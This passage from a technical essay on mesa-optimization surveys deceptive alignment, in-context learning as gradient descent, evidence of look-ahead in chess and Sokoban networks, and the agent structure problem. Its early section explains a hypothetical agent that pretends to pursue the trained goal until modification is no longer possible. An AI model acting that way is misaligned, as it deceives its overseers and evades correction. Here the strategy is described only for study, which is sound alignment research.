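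The argument about short programs is harder to keep, because it relies on search to compress complicated policies and so gives no reason to expect a controller that steers coherently without search. Demski thought that some of these controllers might be simple anyway, such as one with a model of the world, a represented target and a formula connecting them. A safety measure that limits the computation available for search would also fail to prevent such a system.

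*Deceptive alignment* depends most on mechanism. Hubinger and colleagues use the term for a mesa-optimizer that serves the base objective during training only so that it can pursue its own objective later. In their account, the system's objective must extend beyond the next update to its weights, and the system must have some model of what training selects for and expect the threat of modification to end.

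In their example, an agent navigates a small grid on five occasions. Training rewards it for going to corner A, but its mesa-objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. Developers can modify it only after the first or second occasion. If it goes to B on the first occasion, they change its objective to A, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice and then to B three times, it reaches B three times. An agent that knows this and plans over all five occasions will therefore go to A until training ends.

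A simple rule, "go to A in training and to B afterwards", would produce the same moves as the planning agent. But training never rewards the second half of that rule, so it doesn't make the rule more likely than "always go to A". The reason to expect the switch is that the agent plans, so it depends on a claim about the agent's mechanism. Demski therefore thought that a powerful controller without search could be severely misaligned, but not through an explicitly planned betrayal.

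In his 2025 essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger judges most current language models to be "pretty well aligned". A safe model should behave well, but a deceptively aligned one would too. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, makes a similar point about motives in general. An AI that pursues reward for its own sake, an AI with a mixture of habits tied to particular contexts, and an AI with an almost arbitrary long-term goal could all behave in ways that training favours. Working out which kind an AI is requires evidence about its internals, tests in situations where the three would act differently, or a well-supported account of which kind training tends to produce.

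## In-context learning described as gradient descent

Researchers at ETH Zürich and Google have reported finding mesa-optimizers inside small transformers. Their claim concerns *in-context learning*, in which a trained model picks up a task from examples in its input while its weights stay the same. Given "sea: mer, dog: chien, bread:", a language model will usually continue with "pain", the French for bread. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) points out that on the surface the model is doing what any standard learning algorithm does, taking in examples and returning predictions. The term "in-context learning" refers to this behaviour, whatever method the model uses to produce it.

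*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) proposes that the network fits a small model to the examples in the prompt by gradient descent, the same kind of procedure that developers use to train networks. On this account, the small model exists only in the activations, and the network fits it during a single forward pass from input to output.

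### One gradient step by hand

The experiments use linear regression. In the simplest case, each example pairs a single number x with an answer y, and the small model predicts wx for some weight w. Suppose the prompt contains the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), followed by the query x = 3. The rule is y = 2x, so the right answer is 6.

Gradient descent starts from a guess, here w = 0, and changes it to reduce the error

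L(w) = ½(w − 2)² + ½(2w − 4)².

At w = 0 the slope of L is 1 × (−2) + 2 × (−4) = −10. One step at a learning rate of 0.1 moves w by 0.1 × 10, to 1, so the model predicts 3. (The 2022 paper averages the errors instead of adding them, which would halve this step.)

An attention layer can produce the same number. Each example supplies a key and a value, and the question supplies a query. The layer multiplies each value by the product of its key and the query, then adds up the results. Standard transformers first pass these products through a function called softmax, which turns them into positive shares that sum to 1, but *linear attention* leaves this out. If the keys are the inputs, the values are the answers, the query is 3 and the layer scales its output by 0.1, it computes

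0.1 × (2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3)) = 0.1 × (6 + 24) = 3.

The layer performs the gradient step with the multiplications in a different order. Gradient descent finds w and then multiplies it by 3, whereas the layer multiplies by 3 from the start, so the weight of 1 need not appear inside it.

More layers can carry out more steps of gradient descent. The first layer can also subtract the new predictions, 1 and 2, from the answers in the two examples, leaving remainders of 1 and 2. A second layer does the same calculation on these remainders and adds 0.1 × (1 × 3 + 2 × 6) = 1.5 to the prediction, for a total of 4.5. A third layer would bring the prediction to 5.25.

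### Other methods that give the same answer

Ridge regression also fits a line, but it adds a penalty for large weights. With one input, its weight is the sum of the products xy divided by the sum of the squares x² plus the penalty. With a penalty of 5, the two examples give 10 / (5 + 5) = 1, the same weight as one gradient step. Without the second example, the two methods give different weights. Ordinary least squares, which is ridge regression without a penalty, finds the right rule with or without the second example.

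| Method | Weight from (1, 2) and (2, 4) | Prediction for 3 | Weight from (1, 2) alone | Prediction for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step, rate 0.1 | 1 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Ridge regression, penalty 5 | 1 | 3 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| Least squares | 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 |

Agreement on one prompt therefore doesn't identify the algorithm. Agreement on every prompt would identify only the function, since many procedures compute least squares.

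A single gradient step can also be described in other ways. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), by Shivam Garg and colleagues, includes a baseline that estimates w by averaging the products of each input x and its answer y, which is equivalent to one gradient step from zero at a particular learning rate. Von Oswald's group also notes that a single attention layer can be read as kernel smoothing, which averages the known answers, weighting each by how similar its input is to the new one. They think this reading is too limited for networks with several layers, where the remainders from one step feed into the next.

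### What the experiments compared

In most of their experiments, von Oswald and colleagues used prompts with ten examples, each with ten input numbers and one answer. Every prompt had its own random true weights, so a network could not succeed by memorising them. They trained a single linear attention layer on these prompts and compared it with one step of gradient descent starting from zero weights, with the learning rate that gave the lowest error.

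The two made almost the same predictions on 10,000 new tasks. The researchers also compared *sensitivities*, meaning how much a prediction changes when each input in the question changes, and these matched almost perfectly too. For a linear model, the sensitivities are the fitted weights, so this comparison checks the whole fitted model instead of one prediction at a time.

Both comparisons concern the function, and the researchers acknowledged that the algorithms could still differ. They therefore looked at the layer's weights. After a scale correction that does not change the output, the trained weights matched those in the hand-built construction. A layer with weights halfway between the two sets had the same error as a layer using either set.

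On inputs from a wider range than in training, the layer's error rose quickly, and so did the gradient step's, because a learning rate tuned for small inputs is too high for large ones. If all four numbers in the example were multiplied by ten, the gradient step would give a weight of 100, while ridge regression with a penalty of 5 would give 1.98. Marr recommended looking at failures to tell algorithms apart, and here they strongly favour the gradient step.

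This makes the claim about mechanism unusually well supported for one layer, partly because such a layer can compute little else. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises a proof by Ahn and colleagues that the best weights implement one gradient step with rescaled inputs. In the corridor example, by contrast, someone could always add another program that passed the same tests.

Deeper networks did better than the same number of plain gradient steps and matched GD++, a variant that also transforms the inputs between steps so that one learning rate suits all directions better. A two-layer network that used the same weights twice also passed the weight comparison. For a network with five separate layers, the researchers had to tune two numbers per layer to get a match, and averaging its weights with the construction increased the error. A single layer of softmax attention could not match the gradient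 step, but two attention heads (parallel copies of the mechanism) can approximate it together.

### Training on the next item

The 2022 networks were trained on regression prompts, so their training task was to learn from examples. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, moved closer to language models by training networks to predict the next item in a sequence. Each item was a list of numbers. In the simplest task, a linear rule plus some noise turned one item into the next, and every sequence had a different rule.

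Networks with one layer of linear attention again implemented a gradient step almost exactly. In six-layer networks, the researchers could replace the 3,200 parameters of each attention head with 16 and lose almost no accuracy, but they found the resulting formula hard to interpret as an optimizer, so they used probes instead. The next item became easier to decode in later layers, as one would expect in any network that improves its prediction from layer to layer. A more specific probe tested for the current input multiplied by an inverse matrix that their proposed algorithm needs, and this also became easier to decode in later layers.

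Their strongest evidence for full seven-layer transformers is that prediction error fell with sequence length almost exactly as it did for seven steps of the proposed algorithm. They had tuned the algorithm for accuracy, not for resemblance to the network, so the tuning didn't guarantee the match. But the match is between error curves, and a different algorithm with the same accuracy would produce the same curve.

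The networks' first layer joins each item to the previous one, which is useful for predicting sequences. When regression examples came in the order x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, the network also joined y₁ to the unrelated x₂, and the error rose briefly before it fell. Least squares produces the same rise when given these wrong pairs, so the rise confirms the pairing but doesn't show which fitting procedure follows.

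### Rival accounts of deeper networks

In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022), Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues compared transformers with several textbook algorithms. They sorted their evidence by Marr's levels, placing comparisons of predictions at the computational level and probes at the algorithmic level.

On problems with eight inputs and no noise, their 16-layer transformer agreed closely with least squares. This held even with fewer than eight examples, when infinitely many sets of weights fit the data and least squares gives the smallest. When the researchers added noise to the answers, the transformer most closely matched ridge regression with the best penalty for that amount of noise under Bayesian statistics. Ku and colleagues argue that such ideal solutions help explain a system even if it only roughly approximates them.

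The best match also depended on depth. One-layer networks best matched a single step of gradient descent, though the match was not close. Networks with two to four layers best matched ridge regression, and networks with eight or more layers best matched least squares.

Akyürek and colleagues then trained probes on the activations to recover the sum of the products xy, which is 10 in the example, and the least-squares weights. The probes recovered the sum around layer 7 and the weights around layer 12, which is the expected order. But finding the sum doesn't show which algorithm the network uses, because both use it. Gradient descent multiplies it by 0.1, and ridge regression divides it by 10. The probes also had to be nonlinear, whereas a linear probe could read these quantities in the hand-built networks.

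*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023), by Fu and colleagues, argues that deeper transformers use a second-order method and not gradient descent. Second-order methods take account of how fast the slope changes. The best-known is Newton's method, which can find the 1/5 that least squares needs in the example by repeatedly replacing a guess m with m(2 − 5m). Starting from 0.1, the next guesses are 0.15, 0.1875 and about 0.199. Multiplying all four guesses by 10 gives weights of 1, 1.5, 1.875 and about 1.99. Gradient descent at a rate of 0.1 gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875. After the first two weights, Newton's method approaches the correct weight of 2 faster, so researchers can tell the methods apart by how fast the error falls from layer to layer.

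The gradient descent and Newton's method accounts are more similar than their names suggest. In the 2023 algorithm for deep networks, most layers work on the question's input and only one takes a gradient step. In the example, those layers would gradually turn the 3 into 3/5, or 0.6, and a single gradient step at a rate of 1 would then give 10 × 0.6 = 6. Most of the layers are therefore used to divide by 5, which is also what Newton's method is for. *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (2024) offers an explanation of why transformers perform like Newton's method on linear data. On either account, the transformer improves a fitted line layer by layer, but predicting the error after three layers requires choosing between them.

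### The objection from pretrained language models

In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) argue that the regression experiments support the claim that some setting of a transformer's weights makes it carry out gradient descent on a given task. They argue that these experiments provide little evidence about whether language models trained on ordinary text do so.

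Some of their evidence is weak. They calculate that the 2022 construction would require more than 99.99% of the entries in certain weight matrices of LLaMA-7B, a 2023 language model, to be zero, and they find far fewer zeros. But the construction is not unique, because rotating the coordinates in which a network stores its inputs would fill those matrices with nonzero numbers without changing what it computes.

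Their argument about order is better. A gradient step on a batch of examples gives the same result in any order, but LLaMA-7B's predictions changed considerably when the researchers reordered eight news articles with their topic labels. This rules out exact equivalence with batch gradient descent, but not with every variant of it. The transformers used for language process each example using only the earlier ones, so stacked gradient steps in such a network can also depend on order.

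Shen and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA-7B by gradient descent on the examples they would otherwise have put in the prompt. Prompting was usually more accurate. On the news task, fine-tuning reached 42% accuracy with eight examples and needed 512 to reach 69%. The ten most likely next tokens differed more between prompting and fine-tuning than between two orderings of the same prompt.

These results are strong evidence against the claim that prompting is equivalent to fine-tuning the model, but weaker evidence against von Oswald's hypothesis, in which the fitted weights are temporary activations and not the model's permanent weights. The researchers tried updating only part of one layer, but say they could not search all possible sub-models. They also concede that an equivalence for every task may be too strong a claim to test.

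The 2023 experiments answer one part of the objection, since those networks learned from next-item prediction. But the sequences they learned from followed linear rules, which makes them very unlike text, and von Oswald and colleagues call the result a toy model. Later work has extended the theory without closing this gap. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes a form of gradient descent for classification tasks with softmax attention. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that a transformer may learn "an optimizer, not only an estimator", but notes that the regression setting deliberately leaves out the meaning of language. It adds that the training data shape the algorithm. If inputs usually vary more in some directions than in others, a network can learn to correct for this in advance, and would presumably do worse when the pattern changes.

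### An objective over predictions

Whether a network that takes gradient steps is a mesa-optimizer depends on how strictly one reads the definition. The single layer computes 0.1 × (6 + 24) without comparing candidate weights or calculating the squared error, which appears only in the researchers' derivation. A deeper network that stores and reduces the remaining errors comes closer to a search. Von Oswald and colleagues say they use the word to emphasise that the network acquired the procedure through training.

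Even a network that fully met the definition would have an objective about predictions. Suppose the examples in the prompt pair hours of heating with the rise in a room's temperature. The inner procedure reduces its error by changing w to fit the readings, which it can't change, and nothing in it favours a warm room. The objective also changes with the prompt, because a new set of examples defines a new error to reduce.

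A thermostat could use the fitted model to choose how long to heat the room to reach 20 degrees. The combined system would then have a target in the world, but the target would come from the part that chooses the heating time. Inferring such a goal from in-context gradient descent requires the premise that the network also selects actions by their predicted effects. A language model that fitted its prompts in some other way could still have such goals.

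## Whether chess and Sokoban networks search

Chess and Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, are good places to look for a network that chooses actions by their predicted effects. Playing either game well seems to require looking ahead, and the rules are simple enough that researchers know what looking ahead would involve. Some neural networks play these games well without an external search program. Their play supports the claim that they act as if they plan, and since 2024 several groups have examined the networks' internals to find the mechanism.

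### Four parts of a search

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, distinguish a plan from a search. A plan is a sequence of future actions. A search generates several complete or partial plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the one with the highest value. A network could therefore contain a plan without having searched for it, just as someone can follow a memorised route.

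Their definition gives us four things to look for in a network:

- Candidates: it generates more than one possible action or plan.
- Consequences: it represents what each candidate would lead to.
- Scores: it rates the candidates by some criterion.
- Choice: the scores determine what it does.

The exit-seeking planner in the corridor has all four. Choice needs a separate test, because the CoinRun agent ran straight through the wall even though its critic predicted a large reward there.

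### A chess network trained on an engine's estimates

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained transformers to imitate Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess program, which searches through sequences of moves. They took 10 million games from Lichess, containing about 530 million different positions. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position to estimate the chance of winning after it, producing 15.3 billion estimates. The largest transformer, with 270 million parameters and 16 layers, learned to predict the estimate from the position and the move.

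To play a game, a short program runs the network on every legal move and picks the one with the highest predicted chance of winning. In fast games against people on Lichess, the system reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. It also got every move right in 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in training, so memorised positions can't explain the result.

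An earlier version of the paper was called *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*. The title is accurate in that nothing outside the network explores sequences of moves. But the outer program does list candidate moves, score them and choose by the scores, much as a DQN agent does. It doesn't work out the opponent's possible replies, so if the system represents them at all, it must do so inside the network.

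Ruoss and colleagues write that their system cannot explicitly plan ahead and solves puzzles only because its estimates are good. This correctly describes the program around the network, but it doesn't explain how the network arrives at good estimates. A transformer with 16 layers carries out 16 stages of computation in sequence, and it could use them to follow a few lines of play.

In one experiment, they varied the number of layers in smaller networks while keeping the number of parameters the same. Puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with two layers, 40.5% with four, 79.5% with eight, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. We would expect deeper networks to do better if the layers carried out successive steps of look-ahead, but also if later layers recognised more complicated patterns.

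The system's weaknesses also don't show whether it searches. Its rating against other programs was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that programs may punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely than people do, that people resign lost games while programs play on, and that ratings against people and against programs may not be comparable. The system also sometimes failed to finish games it was winning. Several winning moves could receive the same top estimate, so it might begin one mating sequence and then switch to another. A network that looked ahead well could do the same if its estimates came in coarse steps and it had no memory of its previous move, so this behaviour doesn't show that the system plays without a plan.

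In the Lichess games, the researchers dealt with this problem by letting Stockfish, a conventional search program, choose among the top five moves when all of them had an estimated chance of winning above 99%. Stockfish therefore helped finish some of the games behind the 2895 rating.

### Future moves inside Leela

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the activations of a similar network. The network comes from Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a tree search. Jenner's group used the network without the search. It is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters that receives a position and returns a probability for every legal move. Each of the 64 squares has its own activations in every layer, so researchers can examine what the network stores at a particular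 square.

The researchers picked positions where look-ahead seemed most likely. From 900,000 Lichess puzzles, they kept those that Leela solved and a much weaker network did not. The opponent's reply also had to be easy to guess, so that there was one clear line of play. About 22,500 puzzles remained. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and a white rook then gives checkmate on h4. Without the rook move, White would lose the knight for nothing.

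The researchers then used activation patching. For each puzzle, they altered the board by a single piece or pawn so that Leela no longer favoured the winning move while the weak network's output hardly changed. They patched activations from the altered board into a run on the original board, one square and one layer at a time.

They measured Leela's confidence in the winning move in log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a move with probability p. Patching the square where the third move would land (h4 in the example) in the tenth layer lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. For comparison, patching the most influential of the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to take 50% down to 37%.

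Attention heads carry information between squares. One head in the twelfth layer often carries it from the landing square of the third move (h4) to that of the first (g6). This is one of the head's 4,096 connections between pairs of squares. Setting it to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing the other 4,095 together.

Other heads follow the moves of a particular piece. The researchers counted 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move is a rook move, the rook heads could help the network compute what the rook would attack from its new square. When the researchers blocked the matching heads from carrying information out of that square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

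Finally, they trained a probe to predict the landing square of the third move, given the landing square of the first. It was correct on 92% of held-out puzzles. The same kind of probe was 15% accurate on a network with random weights.

Together these experiments are good evidence that Leela represents a later move and that the representation affects its current choice. But Jenner and colleagues followed one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether Leela compares several lines, which they would call search. Their selection of puzzles also made such a comparison harder to see, because following other lines very far is of little use when there is only one winning move and one obvious reply.

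### Learned patterns and selected positions

A sceptic might say that Leela has learned a pattern instead of searching. Strong players can recognise a knight sacrifice that opens the way for a rook without working through the moves. A network that had stored this pattern would still need to check that the rook could reach h4, so patching h4 would disrupt its choice of move, and a probe could learn to identify the square.

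The experiment with the piece heads is harder to explain in this way, because it suggests that the network applies general machinery for rook moves to a rook that has not yet arrived. Still, Jenner and colleagues say they can't describe precisely how the look-ahead works, and without such a description, the line between look-ahead and an elaborate pattern remains unclear. The dispute over Clock and Pizza had the same difficulty, even though researchers knew far more about those networks.

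The choice of positions also limits the conclusion. Jenner's group does not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. In 83% of their puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. In puzzles where the squares differed, the effects were weaker, and the special connection in the twelfth-layer head mattered less than the rest of that head. This head may be specialised for sacrifices.

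*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several possible sequences of moves. That would supply the candidates missing from the earlier evidence, but it would not show that Leela rates the sequences and chooses between them by those ratings. Cruz also finds that the look-ahead varies greatly with the position.

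*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner's tests on what it calls forgotten puzzles, in which the right move keeps only a residual probability, to find out whether look-ahead fails in these puzzles or works normally and is then overridden. The subtitle, "Learned Priors Override Look-Ahead", indicates the second. If this is right, the network can work out a winning line and still play a different move, and someone who used the look-ahead to predict Leela's moves would be wrong in those positions.

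Leela's fixed number of layers also limits how far it can follow a line of moves. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) tests a newer Leela network, BT4, on puzzles from mate in one to mate in five. Sorting puzzles by length can show the length at which a network begins to fail, but not how it solves the puzzles it gets right.

The way these networks were trained doesn't show that they search. Ruoss's network was trained on estimates from Stockfish's searches, and Leela on tree searches run by an earlier version of itself. But a network can learn to imitate the results of a search without repeating its steps, just as a person can memorise a table of square roots without calculating them.

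### A Sokoban agent that gains from waiting

In Sokoban, an agent moves around a small grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. It can't pull them, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and a single push can make a level impossible to solve.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network to play Sokoban with ordinary reinforcement learning, without giving it a model of the rules or a planning procedure. The version that later researchers studied most has three layers, each with a grid of activations that matches the board. It runs through the layers three times before every move and keeps its activations from one move to the next. It solved 99% of new levels from the easiest set.

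Guez and colleagues took a "behaviourist approach" to planning. They looked for three signs of planning: coping with new levels, learning from little data, and making good use of extra thinking time. To test the last, they made the trained agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level. Its performance on medium-difficulty levels improved by about 5%.

Extra time also helps procedures that don't plan. For example, one can solve a maze without loops by repeatedly walling off every cell that has only one open neighbour, apart from the start and the exit. Each round shortens the dead ends until only the correct route is left, but the procedure never proposes or scores a route. The Sokoban network also works largely by combining information from neighbouring squares, so extra time might help it simply by letting information spread across the board.

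Guez's group asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that copies a planner almost perfectly. The difference may not matter on familiar levels, but on a larger board the copy could fail where the planner would not.

### Reading routes off the agent

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in the network's activations. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans and evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and if those plans influence its actions.

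They trained one kind of probe to predict, for each square, whether the agent will step onto it later in the level, and from which direction. They trained another to predict whether a box will leave the square, and in which direction the agent will push it. Each probe reads only one layer's 32 activations for that square. Probes that read the picture of the board instead did far worse, even when their input included the neighbouring squares. The activations at a single square therefore contain information that depends on much of the rest of the board.

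If we draw each prediction as an arrow, the arrows usually form routes from the boxes to the targets, and these routes extend well beyond the next move. A similar probe by Taufeeque's group in 2024 predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy.

Bush's group also watched the arrows change as the network ran. Routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, several at a time. In some levels, a short route appeared first, turned out to be blocked and gave way to a longer one. In others, the network reassigned a box to a different target. Bush and colleagues interpret these changes as the network evaluating its plans. This interpretation is the weakest part of their case because it rests on examples interpreted by eye. A procedure that erased arrows near obstacles might look much the same.

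There is stronger evidence that the routes improve with time. When the agent had to wait five steps, the arrows predicted what it would later do with steadily greater accuracy. During training, the arrows appeared along with the agent's ability to solve more levels after a wait.

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues also found that their agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. Most of these circles began in the first five steps of a level. The accuracy of the routes improved 60% faster per step during circles than at comparable times outside them. When the researchers made the agent wait for six steps at the start, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared.

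The Sokoban researchers conclude that the agent paces to get more computing time. This explains why training preserved the habit, since starting a level with a half-finished route leads to irreversible mistakes. But the agent may not represent a need for more time. Reinforcement learning could have strengthened circling in unclear positions because levels where the agent circled tended to end better.

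### Editing the routes

To test whether the routes control the agent, Bush and colleagues built levels that the agent could solve by a short path or a long one. Without edits, it took the short path. They then edited its activations to mark the squares of the short path as "never" and to add an arrow pointing to the start of the long path. They counted an edit as successful if the agent solved the level by the long path.

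Edits succeeded in 90% to 99% of attempts for routes the agent would walk, depending on the layer, and in 56% to 81% for routes along which it would push a box. Edits of the same size in random directions succeeded in 4% to 34%. The researchers supplied only the beginning of the long route, and in the examples they show, the network filled in the rest. This suggests that a process inside the network builds routes from whatever the activations contain.

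Taufeeque's group made finer edits in 2024, on difficult ordinary levels. They changed the direction a box should leave a square, and the agent followed the new direction in 49.3% of cases. Many of the failures involved pushes that would have left a box stuck. The figure rose to 82.5% when they counted an edit as successful if the agent followed any of the three alternative directions. If they stopped editing, the agent usually found a better route and took it.

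The figures fit two explanations of these failures. The agent may check a route before following it. Or, as the researchers suggest, the network may have received contradictory information, because they edited one square while the activations for other squares still held the old route.

The researchers concluded that they had strong evidence of a plan but very little of a search. They looked for a representation of how good each plan was but did not find one. The amount of waiting a level required also did not match the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, examines to solve it. They therefore suggested, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and select the one with the highest value.

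### How routes grow and compete

A year later, an overlapping group reached a different conclusion after working out part of the procedure from the network's weights. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 of the network's channels, which are grids of activations, and found that 59 store routes. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high activation at a square means that a box on that square will go right, so the channel can be read without a probe.

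They tested this by erasing what the channels had carried over from the previous step. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the proportion of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. The difference in number does not explain the larger drop, because erasing a random 37 of the path channels still reduced the proportion by 41.3%.

A route starts when the weights that process the board activate path channels next to boxes and targets. Other weights then extend the route, so that an activation for "right" at one square produces another at the next square to the right. A mirror-image set of weights extends routes backwards from targets. The weights that allow a route to turn are weaker, so routes tend to continue straight until something stops them.

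Walls produce negative activations that travel back along the route and erase it, until they reach a point where a different direction can take over. In one level, the researchers forced the activations at a wall to be positive, and the network drew a route straight through the wall. Where routes in two directions compete for a square, each suppresses the other and the stronger one survives. In a level with two equally good routes, removing the weights that cause this suppression left both routes active.

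Taufeeque and colleagues used these findings to extend the agent's abilities. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, and long routes tended to fade on bigger ones. They multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, which let the network solve a 40-by-40 level. They also found the route-extending weights and the competition between directions in four other networks they had trained separately, so the account isn't limited to one network, although 21 of the 96 channels remain hard to interpret.

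### Whether the Sokoban agent has an objective

The 2025 paper concludes from these results that agentic mesa-optimizers exist and that this network is one. It argues that the activations in the path channels resemble a value function, which scores actions by how good their results will be. Positive activation spreads from targets, negative activation spreads from obstacles, and the network selects the direction with the stronger activation.

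The scores differ from the training reward, however. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1, so if the scores matched it, longer routes would score lower, but the activations do not reflect length at all. The agent usually takes the shorter route because the two ends of a shorter route meet sooner, and the route that connects first tends to suppress the other.

The researchers used this to make the agent choose the longer of two routes. Someone who had watched it only on ordinary levels might have said that it picks the shortest route, which is a good as-if description until the longer route wins the race. The researchers knew where to look for a failure because they knew the mechanism.

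This way of scoring may also explain why the 2024 attempt to find a plan's value in the network failed. The network seems to have no single number for a whole plan. It has a strength for each direction at each square, and competition between neighbouring squares determines the route. This is not quite a search on a strict reading of the 2024 definition, which requires selecting the plan with the highest value, but on a looser reading it is a search from both ends with a rough learned score.

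It is less clear whether the network is a mesa-optimizer, which by definition has an explicitly represented objective. Some channels mark the target squares, and the weights extend routes from them, but the preference for putting boxes on targets is spread across those weights. The edits described so far change which route the agent follows to a target. A stronger test would edit the network to treat some other kind of square as a target, then check whether it used its existing mechanism to build new routes there. If it did, that would show that researchers can separate the objective from the procedure for achieving it.

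Judged by the four-part checklist, the three systems come out as follows:

| System | Candidates | Consequences | Scores | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained on Stockfish's estimates, with its outer program | yes, every legal move | not examined inside the network | yes, predicted chance of winning | yes, the program picks the top score |
| Leela's network without tree search | some evidence of several lines | yes, in selected puzzles | not shown for lines of play | later moves influence the choice, but perhaps not in every position |
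| Sokoban network | yes, partial routes | partly, as changes of position and obstacles | partly, as strengths at each square | yes, the stronger direction suppresses the other |

The evidence for search is strongest in the Sokoban network, but its design probably helped. Its layers are grids that match the board, it repeats the same computation several times, and it can keep an unfinished route for the next step. Guez's group also tried a recurrent network whose activations did not form a grid. It solved 74% of the easiest levels, compared with 99% for the grid-based network, and a smaller network of the same type did not improve with waiting. Bush's group also found evidence of planning in a network that played a simplified Pac-Man and in a non-recurrent network that played Sokoban. They still consider it an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

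## What competent behaviour proves about internal structure

Researchers had to examine the activations of each game-playing network to find routes and future moves inside it. A proof that any sufficiently competent system must have a certain structure would save much of this work. But a lookup table can copy any agent's behaviour for a limited time while sharing none of its structure. Such a proof must therefore either assume something that rules out lookup tables or reach a conclusion that is also true of them.

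### A table that holds a conversation

The philosopher Ned Block described the best-known table of this kind in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). His machine takes the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person or machine. Programmers first list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party's remarks are all sensible. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types that conversation's second sentence. It continues in the same way until the hour is up.

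This machine looks up its replies without working anything out. Block held that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply in advance. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its processing, shows that it lacks intelligence.

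The same trick produces a lookup-table agent. Suppose an agent receives one of ten observations at each of twenty steps and chooses between two actions each time. There are 10²⁰ possible sequences of twenty observations, and the table also needs entries for shorter sequences because the agent acts after every observation. That makes about 1.1 × 10²⁰ entries. At one bit per entry, the table would fill about 14 million one-terabyte drives, and each further step would multiply the number of drives by ten.

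Block's machine would have to store far more. He supposed that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's test takes about 100 of them, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He was attacking a definition of intelligence, so he needed only a machine that is logically possible. But someone who wants to know what training has produced can ignore this machine, because it is physically impossible.

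Block considered adding a limit of this kind to the definition, so that a system counts as intelligent only if its search doesn't grow exponentially. He answered that such a limit is already a condition on internal processing, which was what he had been arguing for. I think he was right, because a limit on size or computation is a fact about the machine, and anyone who uses it to infer structure from behaviour is using a linking premise.

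A limit on size also leaves some strange designs possible. Block imagined a computer that imitates a person by calculating the path of every particle in their body. It needs the same apparatus to run for a decade as for an hour, so it avoids the growth that makes the lookup table impossible. Whether it is built like an agent depends on whether we count the simulated person as part of its structure.

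### From a size limit to structure

A limit on program size excludes nearly all tables. There are fewer than 2^(k+1) programs of at most k bits, while the twenty-step task allows about 2^(1.1 × 10²⁰) policies. Even with a limit of a trillion bits, only a vanishingly small fraction of those policies can be written as programs that short. One might hope that most programs that are small enough and do well in many environments are built like agents.

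This hope is known as the *agent structure problem*. A page of that name calls it a "pre-formal conjecture" that a system with agent-like behaviour probably has agent-like structure, and traces the idea within this field to a short 2019 post by Scott Garrabrant. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, gave his own version in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) and offered a bounty for progress.

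The behavioural half of the conjecture is fairly clear, but the structural half is much less so. In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Alex Altair (2024) says that a system shows agent behaviour if its presence changes what happens, and that the behaviour is more agentic the more specific the target it hits. On structure, he asks what "structure" and "modular" could mean mathematically, what makes one thing a model of another, and how a planning module relates to search. Until these questions are answered, the conjecture can't be stated exactly enough to prove.

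A small program that succeeds in many environments may still lack parts we expect an agent to have. A wall-following program, for example, gets through many mazes without searching.

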